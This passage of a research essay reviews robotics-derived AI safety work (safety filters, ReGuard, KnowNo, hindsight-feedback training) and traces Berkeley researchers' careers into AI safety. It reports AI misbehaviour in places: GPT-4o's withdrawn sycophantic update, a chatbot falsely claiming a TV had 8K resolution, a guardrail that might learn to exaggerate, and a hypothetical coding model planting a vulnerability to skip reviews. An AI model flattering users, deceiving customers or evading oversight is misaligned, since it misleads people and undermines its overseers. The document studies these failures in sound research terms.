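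Automatic checks avoid the problem where a correct answer exists, but they can't determine whether advice to a gambler was good. Large sets of comparisons still depend on a model of people, because developers usually train reward models on them with the Boltzmann formula. More data averages out random mistakes, but if most raters prefer a confident answer to a correct one, the reward model will learn that preference more accurately. Tests that compare its choices with human labels won't reveal an error that the labels share. The method in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting* has the same limitation, because it adds caution only where models or raters are unsure, and raters can be confidently wrong.

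There is also evidence that an explicit human model still helps. The best human model for AssistanceZero, the Minecraft assistant, combined imitation with planning, similar to the compromise Shah and colleagues recommended in 2019.

The clearest evidence about users' ratings came from ChatGPT. In April 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's model, GPT-4o, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI explained in May that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, and that this, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The company had plenty of data and a very capable model, and the update had done well in automatic evaluations and in trials with users. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight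 to the users who liked it.

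## Safety filters and hindsight feedback at Princeton and Carnegie Mellon

The methods in the earlier sections estimate what a person wants, and they can fail when that estimate is wrong. Control engineers, who design systems such as autopilots, can prevent some disasters without that estimate. They work out which situations make a failure unavoidable and keep the machine out of them, whatever its goal. Jaime Fernández Fisac's lab at Princeton and Andrea Bajcsy's at Carnegie Mellon use this approach for robots that work near people, and have extended it to language models.

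In *Human-AI Safety*, Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) distinguish a person's values from their needs. Values belong in the reward function, so a car can accept a slightly rougher ride to go faster. Needs, such as staying alive and solvent, are constraints that the machine must satisfy at all times, so no gain in speed makes up for a crash.

### Braking while there is still room

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards stopped traffic, and its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second. It needs 20² ÷ (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. At a gap of 39 metres, a collision is unavoidable even though the car hasn't hit anything yet. A safety filter therefore has to brake before the gap falls to 40 metres.

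The filter has three parts. A fallback policy, here braking as hard as possible, is designed only to avoid failure. A monitor checks whether the fallback would still work if the car took the action its ordinary controller proposes. If it wouldn't, an intervention rule replaces the proposed action with a safe one.

Suppose the gap is 52 metres and the controller proposes holding its speed for half a second. That would leave 42 metres, which is enough to stop, so the filter allows it. If the controller instead proposes accelerating to 21 metres per second over the same half second, the car would cover 10.25 metres and then need 44.1 metres to stop. Only 41.75 metres would be left, so the filter brakes immediately.

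Real brakes and roads vary, so engineers treat the problem as a game against an imaginary opponent who picks the worst disturbance within some range. They define a margin that is negative when the system has failed, such as the gap to the next car, and give each state a value:

V(state) = the smallest future margin, if the machine plays as well as possible and the opponent plays as badly for it as possible

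If V is negative, failure is unavoidable in the worst case. With perfect brakes, V is 12 metres at a gap of 52. If a wet road might reduce the braking to 4 metres per second every second, the opponent will choose the wet road, the car will need 50 metres and V will be only 2. Software can calculate V by working backwards one step at a time:

V(state) = max over actions, min over disturbances, of the smaller of (margin now, V(next state))

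An exact filter guarantees safety if the system starts in a safe state and the disturbances stay within the assumed range. The guarantee holds for any controller, including one with the wrong reward function. It also holds with a poor fallback policy, but the filter then has to intervene earlier. For example, a fallback that brakes half as hard needs 80 metres to stop.

### How far to trust a forecast of a pedestrian

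The assumed range is harder to choose when the disturbance is a person. Someone walking at 1 metre per second could be anywhere within 3 metres of their current position after three seconds, and a robot that avoids the whole circle may never get across the room. Predicting where the person is going narrows the range, but the prediction may be wrong.

In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018), Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues had a robot estimate how well it was predicting a person's movements. In their example, a small drone flying around a walking person used the Boltzmann model, which assumes that people usually take the shortest route to their goal. The model's parameter β represented the drone's confidence in the model. If the person walks around a coffee spill that the drone can't detect, β should fall because the person isn't taking the route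 the model expects. Bobu and colleagues later used β in the same way for pushes on a robot arm.

Suppose the person's goal is 5 metres ahead, and they can step 1 metre forward or 1 metre sideways. Stepping sideways makes their route about 1.1 metres longer, and the probability that they do so is about 0.002% if β is 10 and 49% if β is 0.05. One sideways step therefore multiplies the odds of the low β by nearly 30,000, while a forward step only halves them. At a low β the forecast spreads in every direction, and the drone keeps its distance. The software tracks about ten values of β and gives less weight to old observations, so its confidence can recover.

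The planner rejects any point on a path where the chance of a collision is above 1%, after allowing for how far the drone might drift off course. It uses the risk at the most dangerous moment as the risk of the whole path. This can underestimate the risk, because five moments with a 0.8% risk each could add up to 4%. Fisac and colleagues point out that the drone replans constantly and can change course as the estimated risk rises.

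They recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them around a simulated drone, comparing their method with fixed values of β. When the person walked straight to a goal that the software included in its model, all the methods did about equally well. When the person walked around the coffee spill, the adaptive drone almost always kept a safe distance and arrived sooner than the others. When the person headed for a goal outside the model, it kept about the same distance as the others but was several seconds faster. The recorded people couldn't react to the drone, which suited the method because it assumes no reaction. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) speeds up this kind of forecasting.

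### Can a conversation have a safety filter?

Bajcsy and Fisac's 2024 paper proposed using safety filters for generative AI. In their example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. Telling the child to get a bowl seems harmless, but the child may choose a metal one and put it in the microwave. A filter would predict this and change the advice to specify a microwave-safe bowl. Most guardrails for language models instead check the text of a single answer and block it if it looks harmful.

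The main objection is that text has no agreed state space or failure set. Engineers can describe a car by its position and speed, and everyone agrees on what a crash is. Nobody has a comparable list of variables for a conversation, or a complete list of the ways it could harm someone.

Bajcsy and Fisac propose using the AI system's own internal representation of the conversation as the state. The system predicts how the user might respond, and the failure set contains every internal state in which the system judges that it may have violated one of the user's critical needs. They suggest basing those judgements on rules from designers, the model's common sense, explicit feedback (about an allergy, for example) and inference from a person's behaviour. As an informal test, they gave GPT-4 a conversation about making popcorn, and it pointed out that the bowl might not be microwave-safe.

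This lets Bajcsy and Fisac state a safety theorem for conversations, but the theorem guarantees only that the system never reaches a state it classifies as a failure. If its representation doesn't distinguish metal bowls from plastic ones, the child can start a fire even though the theorem holds. The approach also brings back some of the reward inference problem, since the system has to learn what people need, although that question is narrower than what they want and common sense is more helpful in answering it. Bajcsy and Fisac expect learned filters to offer only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future, so rare but severe failures would remain possible.

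Recent work on robots has examined both parts of this answer, the representation and the predictions. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) studies filters that work on a neural network's internal representation. If a safe state and an unsafe one have the same representation, the filter must treat them alike, so it either blocks a safe action or allows a dangerous one. Of three designs, the one that used a separate network trained only on safety labels blocked the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals.

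*When World Models Lie* (2026) deals with wrong predictions. If the model predicts a harmless outcome for a dangerous action, the filter intervenes too late. The proposed filter compares each prediction with the actual outcome and becomes more cautious as the errors grow, much as the drone did with pedestrians.

### Guardrails that recover instead of refusing

The two labs tested the proposal together. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) built a guardrail called ReGuard from a language model with about 1 billion parameters. They defined failure by outcomes, such as a collision or an overspent budget, and trained the model by reinforcement learning in simulators that measured those outcomes. One network learned to predict an unavoidable failure and to choose a safe alternative.

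In the first experiment, each model steered a simulated car past obstacles using only a text description of the scene:

| What steered the car | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Policy with access to the car's true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Policy trained on a language model's safety judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
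| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The larger models had no training on this task, and newer ones might do much better. The policy in the third row is the more useful comparison because its training also used reinforcement learning. It did far worse because a language model judged whether each action would turn out to be safe, and those judgements were unreliable.

ReGuard's monitor detected only 56% of the cases in which its own fallback would have failed after a proposed action. An exact filter would detect all of them, so the theorem doesn't apply to ReGuard as built.

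Pandya and colleagues then used ReGuard to supervise other language models as they drove. They compared it with a monitor modelled on LlamaGuard, Meta's guardrail for chatbots, which stopped the simulation when it predicted that the next action would cause a failure. The monitor produced the fewest failures, but no more cars reached the goal than without a guardrail, and a real car is still on the road after its software blocks an action. Adding a recovery policy hardly helped. The monitor still checked only the next step, like a filter that lets a car continue at a gap of 30 metres because it won't crash in the next instant. ReGuard got the most cars to the goal with every model it supervised.

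A shopping test was less informative. The agent had to get a cart below $50 by removing at most five items before checkout. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o without special training. The untrained version of ReGuard's model succeeded with five.

The last experiment was closer to a chatbot's situation, because ReGuard could only advise a driver played by another language model. Its advice raised the share of safe trips from 45% to 64%. With a driver who ignored anything that didn't sound urgent, ReGuard emphasised the danger and wrote the recommended action in capitals, and the share rose from 26% to 42%. The researchers had supplied the correct manoeuvre, so ReGuard only had to persuade the driver to follow it. The safety objective depends on where the car ends up and doesn't require the warnings to be accurate. A similar guardrail could therefore learn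 to exaggerate, which is a milder form of the manipulation that Williams and colleagues found in chatbots trained on users' approval.

ReGuard also trains on the outcomes its simulator produces, rather than on the worst response a person might plausibly give. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that many tasks have no reliable simulator and that their guardrail works for only one definition of failure at a time. Bajcsy's Intent Lab lists a 2026 paper, *AnySafe*, on changing that definition while a robot is running. Other control researchers have also taken up language models. In September 2025, Somil Bansal's SIA Lab announced a paper on using the same kind of forward-looking analysis to detect and steer misaligned behaviour.

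### When should a robot ask for help?

A safety filter overrides an action that could lead to disaster, but often the robot just needs to ask what the person meant. If someone says "place the bowl in the microwave" and there are two bowls on the counter, the robot should ask which one. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) developed a method for deciding when to ask. The team, from Princeton and Google DeepMind, included Dorsa Sadigh but not Fisac or Bajcsy.

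In their system, KnowNo, a language model writes four possible next steps and adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". It gives each option a probability. These probabilities can be badly wrong, so the researchers used conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns unreliable scores into sets of answers with a known success rate.

The method starts with a calibration set, in this case 400 example scenarios with the right answers. For each one, the software records an error score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right answer. If the designer wants the robot to succeed 85% of the time, the software sorts the 400 scores from lowest to highest and takes the 341st, because 401 × 0.85 is 340.85 and the method rounds up. If that score is 0.8, the robot will consider every option with a probability of at least 0.2.

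For the bowl instruction, the model might give the plastic bowl 50%, the metal bowl 35% and the other options 5% each. Two options pass the threshold, so the robot asks. If the person had said "the plastic bowl" and the model had given it 90%, only one option would pass and the robot would act.

The guarantee follows from a counting argument. If the new scenario comes from the same source as the 400 examples, its error score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 401 scores. The chance that it is among the lowest 341 is 341 ÷ 401, or just over 85%, and in those cases the right answer is one of the options the robot considers. For tasks with several steps, the software scores the whole sequence by the correct step to which it assigned the lowest confidence. Ren and colleagues also made the threshold slightly stricter, so that a designer who calibrates the robot once can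 be 99% sure of reaching the target.

This works even with a poor language model, because the robot can make up for its model's mistakes by asking for help more often. When Ren and colleagues used GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the last two options in the list, the robot still reached its target but needed help in 86% of scenarios, compared with 67% for Google's PaLM 2.

They tested KnowNo on two real robots, one sorting toy food and the other working in an office kitchen:

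| | Sorting food | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Target success rate | 75% | 85% |
| Chose the right plan | 76% | 87% |
| Completed the task | 74% | 76% |
| Chose the right plan without asking | 41% | 62% |
| Steps at which it asked | 58% | 67% |

A simpler method, which adds up the model's raw probabilities, needed help at 72% of steps in the first task and 81% in the second to choose plans as good as KnowNo's. With KnowNo, the robot asked for help less often, but it still asked at least once in 92% of the sorting trials. The researchers had made the instructions ambiguous on purpose, so a robot with clearer instructions would presumably ask less.

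The kitchen robot chose the right plan often enough to meet the guarantee but finished the task only 76% of the time. The guarantee doesn't cover failures in execution because it assumes that the robot can carry out its plan. It also assumes that the text given to the model mentions every relevant object, that people answer the robot's questions correctly and that new scenarios resemble the calibration set. The last assumption may fail in a home where the family buys new kitchenware or a guest gives the orders.

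Even when all the assumptions hold, the guarantee applies only to the average success rate across instructions. If 5% of instructions involve a metal bowl, the robot could get every one of them wrong and still succeed 85% of the time. Fisac's Safe Robotics Laboratory writes that "safety means more than a low probability of failure". By that standard, conformal prediction is a good way to avoid unnecessary questions but is not enough to prevent a fire.

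*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) applies conformal prediction to a model that checks a robot's candidate actions using images as well as text. In *Value of Information* (2026), Bobu and her colleagues instead use decision theory to choose between asking and acting. Decision theory can account for microwaving the wrong bowl being worse than sorting an egg into the wrong pile, a difference that KnowNo's threshold does not reflect.

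### Rating advice after seeing the consequences

Fisac's group has also worked on how people give feedback to chatbots. In ordinary RLHF, a rater judges a chatbot's advice before anyone has acted on it, so the rating depends partly on how well the rater expects things to turn out. The chatbot can raise that expectation by making false promises. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) proposed simulating what happens next and asking for the rating afterwards.

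Their main example was a shop assistant that knows the features of three products and advises a customer who can't see them. The customer has one essential requirement and wants the lowest price. Buying nothing is worth 0, buying a product that doesn't meet the requirement is worth −1, and buying one that does is worth the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid. If two televisions have 8K resolution and cost $1,438 and $1,860, the cheaper one is worth 1 and the other 0.77. In this case, a chatbot trained on immediate ratings recommended a third television for $1,010 and claimed it had 8K resolution, although its listing didn't specify the resolution.

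A larger language model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, simulated both the customer and the rater in training. It compared pairs of conversations, either immediately or after being told whether the purchase had met the requirement. Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 such comparisons for training in each setting. After PPO training on immediate ratings, a Llama 2 chatbot averaged a satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its advice was worth −0.71 to customers. After training on hindsight ratings, its satisfaction rating was 0.41 and its advice was worth 0.18. The results were similar with DPO and for chatbots that recommended restaurants or courses.

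They then recruited 200 people online. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback and half used one trained with hindsight, and everyone rated the service both before and after finding out about their purchase:

| | Immediate feedback | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the advice | −0.16 | 0.43 |
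| Regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost the same, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot. The study is stronger evidence than most studies of manipulative chatbots because real people made the choices, though they weren't spending their own money. The hindsight chatbot also did better on general tests of truthfulness, although its extra training covered only shopping.

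Customers who learn only about their own purchase can still miss deception. In one case, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The hindsight chatbot said that only a $950 model had them, when a $770 model did too. The customer bought the $950 model, which had the racks, and the simulation never revealed the cheaper option.

The simulation also has to run long enough to include the harm. Liang and colleagues proved that the possible error shrinks exponentially with the number of simulated steps. Suppose each step is worth between 0 and 1 and counts for 90% as much as the one before. The estimated difference in value between two pieces of advice can then be off by up to 3.1 if the simulation stops after 10 steps, but by less than 0.05 if it stops after 50.

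Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator doesn't have to be accurate, because the chatbot can't influence its errors by misleading the customer. When they used the chatbot's own, much smaller model as the simulator, the advice was still worth 0.12. But the chatbot does influence what the customer buys, so if a simulator always overestimates how happy people will be with expensive televisions, training will favour a chatbot that sells them. The shopping experiment largely avoided this problem because the researchers had a table of each product's features. *Beyond Reactive Safety* (2025) uses simulated consequences to improve answers in areas such as health and finance, where no such table exists and the simulator's mistakes affect the chatbot's training much more.

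## Where the researchers went

If robotics labs regularly produced AI safety researchers, many of the people who wrote the papers in the earlier sections should now work on AI safety. The 19 people who wrote six of those papers provide a small test. The papers are on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, inverse reward design, learning from pairs of trajectories, learning from pushes, preferences implicit in the state of a room, and targeted manipulation by chatbots.

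| Destination | Number | People |
|---|---|---|
| Safety at a frontier AI company | 2 | Dragan, Shah |
| Other alignment organisation | 0 | – |
| University alignment group | 2 | Hadfield-Menell (MIT), Russell (Berkeley) |
| Robotics, control or self-driving | 3 | Sadigh (Stanford), Bajcsy (Carnegie Mellon), Sastry (Berkeley) |
| Other | 1 | Seshia (Berkeley, formal verification) |
| Unclassified | 11 | Abbeel, Alexander, Carroll, Krasheninnikov, Losey, Milli, Murphy, Narang, O'Malley, Weisser, Williams |

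The table can't be used to calculate a rate because 11 people are unclassified. The count of two for safety work at frontier companies is also a minimum, since Carroll and Williams, for example, were already studying the safety of language models in 2024.

Half of the eight classified people were not students when they wrote these papers. Russell, Sastry and Seshia were already professors at Berkeley, and Dragan was running her own lab. The other four were students, so their careers are a better test of whether these labs produce alignment researchers. Only Shah went from the lab to a safety team at an AI company. Hadfield-Menell started an alignment group at a university, and Sadigh and Bajcsy started robotics groups.

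The choice of papers probably raised the number of researchers counted as going into AI safety. All six papers were chosen because they matter to alignment, and Dragan co-wrote all of them. The count therefore covers only her collaborators on one subject, and roboticists in general are probably much less likely to end up in AI safety.

### Comparison with other graduates

Berkeley's AI research laboratory listed 37 of its 2026 doctoral graduates with their advisers, and gave the next step for 23 of them (BAIR, 2026). At least five were going into robotics or self-driving, including two to the robotics company Physical Intelligence and one to Waymo. Four were going to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or xAI.

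Only one of those four, Niklas Lauffer, described his research as AI safety. He was joining Google DeepMind, and his advisers, Russell and Seshia, are both among the 19 authors. None of the graduates who worked on robots or self-driving cars reported a move into AI safety. These are first jobs, though, and some graduates may change direction later.

None of the 37 named Dragan as an adviser. She has been on leave since 2023, so if her lab was ever a source of alignment researchers, it may now be producing fewer.

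Moving from robotics to a frontier AI company is not unusual. The *Lab Members* list from Stanford's IRIS Lab, Chelsea Finn's robot-learning lab, gives alumni's later jobs. Of the first ten doctoral alumni listed, four went to Google or Google DeepMind and one to OpenAI. Two of these five, Archit Sharma and Eric Mitchell, were lead authors on the DPO paper. The other five went to Toyota's research institute, an AI company or start-ups. None of the ten job descriptions mentions safety.

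Dragan's group is unusual for how senior its members became. *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024) listed four leaders of the company's main team working on existential risk from AI, including Dragan and Shah. David Lindner, who had worked with both of them on simulating the past, was a researcher on the team.

In a comment on *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, as posted to LessWrong, an online forum where alignment researchers often post, one of its authors said that any figure between 30 and 50 was defensible for the team's size. Dragan, Shah and Lindner would then make up between 6% and 10% of the team. It had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in the first part of 2024, so it had nearly doubled in under two years. Dragan's old lab supplied half of the leadership, but most of the people doing the work must have come from elsewhere.

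### What Dragan does at Google DeepMind

Dragan announced in her 2023 talk, *Optimized Misalignment*, that she would become director for AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. She said she had decided to work in industry as well because AI capabilities were increasing, and that she would build up the company's safety group in the San Francisco Bay Area.

By 2024, according to Shah and colleagues, her organisation included Gemini Safety and Voices of All in Alignment as well as the team working on existential risk. Gemini Safety handled safety training for current models, and Voices of All in Alignment worked on how a model should treat people with different values and viewpoints. Her biography on Underline, a site for conference talks, says she is responsible for the safety of current Gemini models and for making sure that safety keeps up as they become more capable. It also says she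 is on leave from Berkeley and still a co-principal investigator at CHAI.

In April 2025, Dragan, Shah and colleagues set out the company's approach to preparing for artificial general intelligence (AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks) in *Taking a responsible path to AGI*. On 13 October 2026, Dragan and Popa presented Google's approach to safety and security for its new model in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, so Dragan was still a leading figure in Gemini's safety work in late 2026.

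She may also co-lead post-training for Gemini, according to Conference Intel's *What to optimize for*, a summary of a keynote she gave in July 2025. Post-training is everything developers do to turn a model that predicts text into a useful assistant, and safety training is only part of it. If the summary is right, she helps decide what Gemini is rewarded for in general, which is much closer to her old research than a job limited to preventing harm.

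Her leadership of safety work is well documented, but the evidence for her role in post-training as a whole is weak, because the summary appears to be machine-written. A Google DeepMind job advertisement, *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training, DeepMind*, describes Gemini Safety and the Gemini post-training organisation as separate groups that work together. One person could help lead both, so the advertisement doesn't contradict the summary and the wider role remains plausible, but someone could also have confused the two groups.

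It is also unclear whether the existential-risk team still reports to her. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes two years of the team's work without mentioning her. It doesn't cover reporting lines, so the omission is not evidence that she has left the team's management.

### How Shah came to alignment

Shah now heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. He started his doctorate in program synthesis, which means getting software to write programs that meet a given specification. In 2017 he became convinced that making AI safe was important and moved to CHAI, where he worked with Dragan and Russell.

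He has said that he first became worried because of arguments that people would struggle to oversee systems more capable than themselves, and that such systems might reason in ways nobody could follow. These reasons had little to do with robots, since a robot that can't reliably pick up a cup poses neither problem.

He belonged to a robotics lab but had not trained in robotics. His best-known work there, on vases and houses of cards, used small grids and later simulated robots. The work suited someone from his old field because a reward function is also a specification, and he was trying to get the machine to fill in what the specification left out.

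Dragan also learned from her students. She told an audience in 2024 that her route into learning rewards from people "was really through my students", and named Sadigh, Hadfield-Menell and Shah. In the same talk, she borrowed an example from Shah, by then a former student, about a model that writes code. People approve of its changes when the code looks good and passes the tests, so it learns to get changes deployed rather than to write what people want. When someone later gives it more freedom to run experiments, the best way to get changes deployed is to plant a vulnerability that lets it skip future reviews. She also credited Shah and two other alignment researchers, Lawrence and Richard, with an argument about how a language model might learn to plan.

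### The professors

According to Dragan's biography on Underline, her former students became professors at MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Princeton, or went to work at DeepMind, Waymo and Meta. Most of the best-known people in this group went into academia, and some moved further from robotics than others.

Hadfield-Menell, an associate professor at MIT, moved the furthest. Schmidt Sciences' *Humility by Design* describes his recent work on AI assistants that manage people's calendars, inboxes and money. His method, Goals from Open-Ended Dialogue (GOOD), has the assistant list several goals the user might have, rank them by likelihood, ask questions and act only once it is less uncertain. For example, someone who asks an assistant to clear their Friday might want it to cancel the meetings, move them or just stop accepting new ones.

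GOOD is close to an assistance game played in ordinary language, except that the person's goals can change. Hadfield-Menell's team found that people rarely start with a complete plan and often change their minds once they learn what the assistant can do, so GOOD has to keep revising its list of goals. Hadfield-Menell is also extending the method to robots, the reverse of a pipeline from robotics to alignment.

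Fisac works on both robots and chatbots at Princeton. His safety filters began with drones and cars, and his work on hindsight feedback is about chatbots. In *Optimized Misalignment*, Dragan said that Fisac and Hadfield-Menell were both running their own alignment groups, although Fisac calls his the Safe Robotics Laboratory.

Bajcsy, Bobu and Sadigh have stayed closer to robotics. Bajcsy and Fisac tested their guardrails for language models mainly on simulated driving, and Sadigh and her co-authors tested their successor to DPO on simulated robot arms. All three have worked on ideas that matter to alignment without leaving their field, so counting only the people who changed jobs leaves out much of the group's contribution.

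### Members of the lab who didn't study robots

Milli, Carroll and Laidlaw were also part of this group, but their main papers have little to do with robotics. Milli's are about obedience and teaching, Carroll's are about recommender systems and chatbots, and Laidlaw's are about Minecraft and reward hacking.

Of the six papers in the count, only the one on pushes used a physical robot. The others used small grids, a driving simulator or a language model. In most of these papers, replacing "robot" with "program" would not change any equations.

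Dragan is the clearest case of someone who trained in robotics and went on to lead safety at a frontier company. Shah, the other person in that row of the table, took a different path. The evidence that the lab attracted people interested in alignment is stronger than the evidence that robotics training led people into it.

### Were they already worried about AI?

Robotics may have had little to do with why these researchers went into alignment. People who were already worried about advanced AI may have gathered around Russell and Dragan at Berkeley, and studied robots because robots were the machines that most obviously had to act on someone's wishes.

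In *Optimized Misalignment*, Dragan said that she had worked on alignment through robotics because robots needed to be aligned, and that this was "an excuse to do alignment in the near term". She says she started working on alignment just after *Superintelligence* came out.

She had little reason to worry about the robots of the time, which she admits weren't improving very quickly. In her first year at Berkeley, a university magazine put her on its cover with a robot that appeared to be pouring coffee into her mug. The robot couldn't do that, so one person had to pour liquid nitrogen while another blew air. She became alarmed because of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program with no robot body.

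Berkeley's institutions also made alignment easier to study, because a student who wanted to work on what machines should optimise could find advisers, colleagues and money in one place. Shah joined CHAI because it studied alignment. CHAI's early funding included about $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy, which also helped pay for the work on pushing robot arms. The foundation has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and treats risks from AI as a priority.

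All four people in the alignment rows of the table worked or studied at CHAI. Lawrence Chan also worked there as an intern, and Lauffer's adviser founded it. This fits the idea that CHAI mattered more than robotics, but Dragan was at both CHAI and the InterACT Lab, so membership alone can't separate the effects of the two.

However, Dragan's interest may have begun before *Superintelligence* and before she arrived at Berkeley. In *What to optimize for*, the abstract of her 2025 keynote, she traces it to graduate school, when she says she already had an intuition that deciding what to optimise was a deeper and harder problem than working out how.

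This is hard to reconcile with her 2023 talk, in which she said that she hadn't worried about objectives at first. Her early papers help explain the difference, because they covered inferring goals and costs but not the risk that a capable machine might pursue the wrong goal. She probably studied the technical question as a student and began to see it as a safety problem around 2015.

Robotics also raised some questions that hadn't appeared in the same form in the books on AI risk. Bajcsy's work began with people pushing a robot arm, and Sadigh's planner for changing lanes led members of the group to discuss manipulation by cars, years before Carroll studied it in chatbots. A researcher who started from the paperclip maximizer thought experiment might have reached these questions eventually, but would have had no obvious reason to start with lane changes.

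Sadigh, Bajcsy and Bobu also evidently care about robots for their own sake, and not only as a test bed. All three still run groups that work with robots, even though language models have offered an easier way to study human preferences, without hardware that can break, since about 2020.

The rival explanation is therefore strong for Shah, who chose alignment before choosing a robotics lab, but weak for Sadigh, Bajcsy and Bobu. Both explanations are partly right for Dragan. Her work in robotics led her to the problem of inferring what a person wants, while AlphaGo and the debate about advanced AI convinced her that it was urgent.

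### Safety leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic

Other companies' safety leaders came from outside human-robot interaction. Jan Leike did his doctorate on reinforcement learning theory. He co-led OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI more capable than people, and moved to Anthropic in 2024. Paul Christiano, who led earlier alignment work at OpenAI, trained in theoretical computer science. Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI, studied the social side of science and technology. Sam Bowman, who has led alignment research at Anthropic, came from linguistics and natural language processing.

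Joshua Achiam is the closest parallel to the Berkeley group. He came from the same department and some of the same research, but not from work on human-robot interaction. As a doctoral student, he worked with Pieter Abbeel, who co-wrote three of the six papers in the count, on reinforcement learning that stays within safety limits during training. They tested it on simulated robots. Achiam spent nine years on safety research at OpenAI and led its "mission alignment" team.

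Simulated robots were a standard test for reinforcement learning at the time, whatever a researcher's field. Christiano and Leike, for example, taught one to do a backflip. Many people who later worked on language models had therefore used simulated robots at some point, so counting all of them as roboticists would be misleading.

These are a few prominent people, and the list would look different in another year. According to DoNews' *三大巨头接连翻车，大模型的安全防线怎么总绷不住？* (2026), a Chinese-language column, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left in July 2026, the sixth senior safety leader to leave the company in two years. Achiam left at about the same time. OpenAI had closed its superalignment team in May 2024 and its mission alignment team in February 2026. Its safety staff now report to Mia Glaese, the vice-president for research and safety and a former alignment lead. Andrea Vallone,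 who founded OpenAI's model policy team, also joined Anthropic's alignment team.

Google DeepMind's safety leadership has been steadier. Dragan joined in late 2023 and was still presenting the company's safety work three years later. Shah was on the leadership team in 2024 and still wrote for it in July 2026. Their shared history at Berkeley is therefore more visible than it would be at a company that changed its safety leaders every year or two. No comparable group from a human-robot interaction lab stands out among the leaders at OpenAI or Anthropic, so the link between robotics and senior safety jobs depends heavily on one company and on Dragan's career.

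## Which robotics ideas reached Google DeepMind's safety work

Dragan and Shah went to Google DeepMind, but their old methods mostly stayed behind. Their team summarised its work in 2024 and again in July 2026, and neither summary mentions assistance games or inverse reward design. Ideas can outlast the methods that first used them, though, so it is fairer to look for the habits of thought behind the robotics papers. Five of them can be compared with what the team has published:

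| Habit | Example from the robotics work | At Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| The true objective is hidden, and human input is only evidence about it | Inverse reward design | Changed |
| The person is part of the system to be modelled | Cars that predict a driver's reaction | Changed |
| Behaviour is judged over a whole interaction | Choosing between two trajectories | Reversed in one major paper |
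| The machine should seek oversight before consequential acts | The off-switch game | Changed |
| Plan for the worst case | Safety filters | Continued, but with computer security as the model |

### The team's priorities

In 2024, Shah and colleagues described three main bets. Amplified oversight means helping people judge AI outputs they couldn't judge well alone. Frontier safety means testing whether new models can cause a catastrophe. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network.

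*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which lists Dragan as its last author, sets out a broader plan. It sorts risks into four groups. Misuse is harm that a user intends. Misalignment is harm that the AI system knowingly causes against its developer's intent. Mistakes are harms that the system doesn't foresee. Structural risks come from many people, organisations or AI systems acting together, with no single one at fault. The plan covers only misuse and misalignment. To address misalignment, Google DeepMind aims to train an aligned model by improving human oversight, and to limit the damage if that fails.

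By July 2026, the team had shifted its emphasis towards models already in use, and none of the projects described here involves robots. Shah and Farquhar recall that the team used to avoid Gemini's everyday problems because they took a lot of effort and seemed poor guides to future risks. It now works with the Gemini teams on post-training, partly because near-future models may themselves do AI research. The summary gives most prominence to keeping models' written reasoning (chain of thought) readable. The interpretability group has moved most of its effort away from sparse autoencoders, a technique for splitting a network's activity into understandable features, because they did badly on practical tasks. Most of the work on amplified oversight is now about debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a weaker judge.

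### Human input as evidence

In inverse reward design, the robot's software treats the designer's reward function as flawed and estimates what the designer probably meant. Amplified oversight tries to improve the human input instead. Its aim in 2024 was supervision as good as that of a person who understood all the reasons behind an AI system's output. Both approaches allow for imperfect human judgement, but amplified oversight uses the improved judgement as the training signal and doesn't need a separate estimate of the true objective.

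In 2024, Dragan still wanted AI systems to estimate their uncertainty about the reward, and she described keeping a range of possible reward functions as a lesson from her time at Berkeley. She wanted this partly because some behaviour is good in small amounts and bad in large ones. Suppose a tutoring system gets better results by being slightly persuasive. A simple reward model gives persuasion a positive weight, so ten times as much persuasion earns ten times the reward. Training never included that much persuasion, so there is no evidence on whether it is good or bad, and a system that kept several possible reward functions would represent that uncertainty. Shah and Irpan's plan lists uncertainty estimation among the techniques that could strengthen its other defences.

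According to Shah and Farquhar, one group on the team studies how much experiments can reveal about an AI system's beliefs, goals and intentions. The group has proved that generally competent agents must learn a model of the world, and that researchers can recover this model from behaviour without assuming that the agent is strongly rational. This work is close to inverse reinforcement learning, except that researchers infer an AI system's goals instead of a person's. It grew out of the team's long-running work on causality, not out of robotics.

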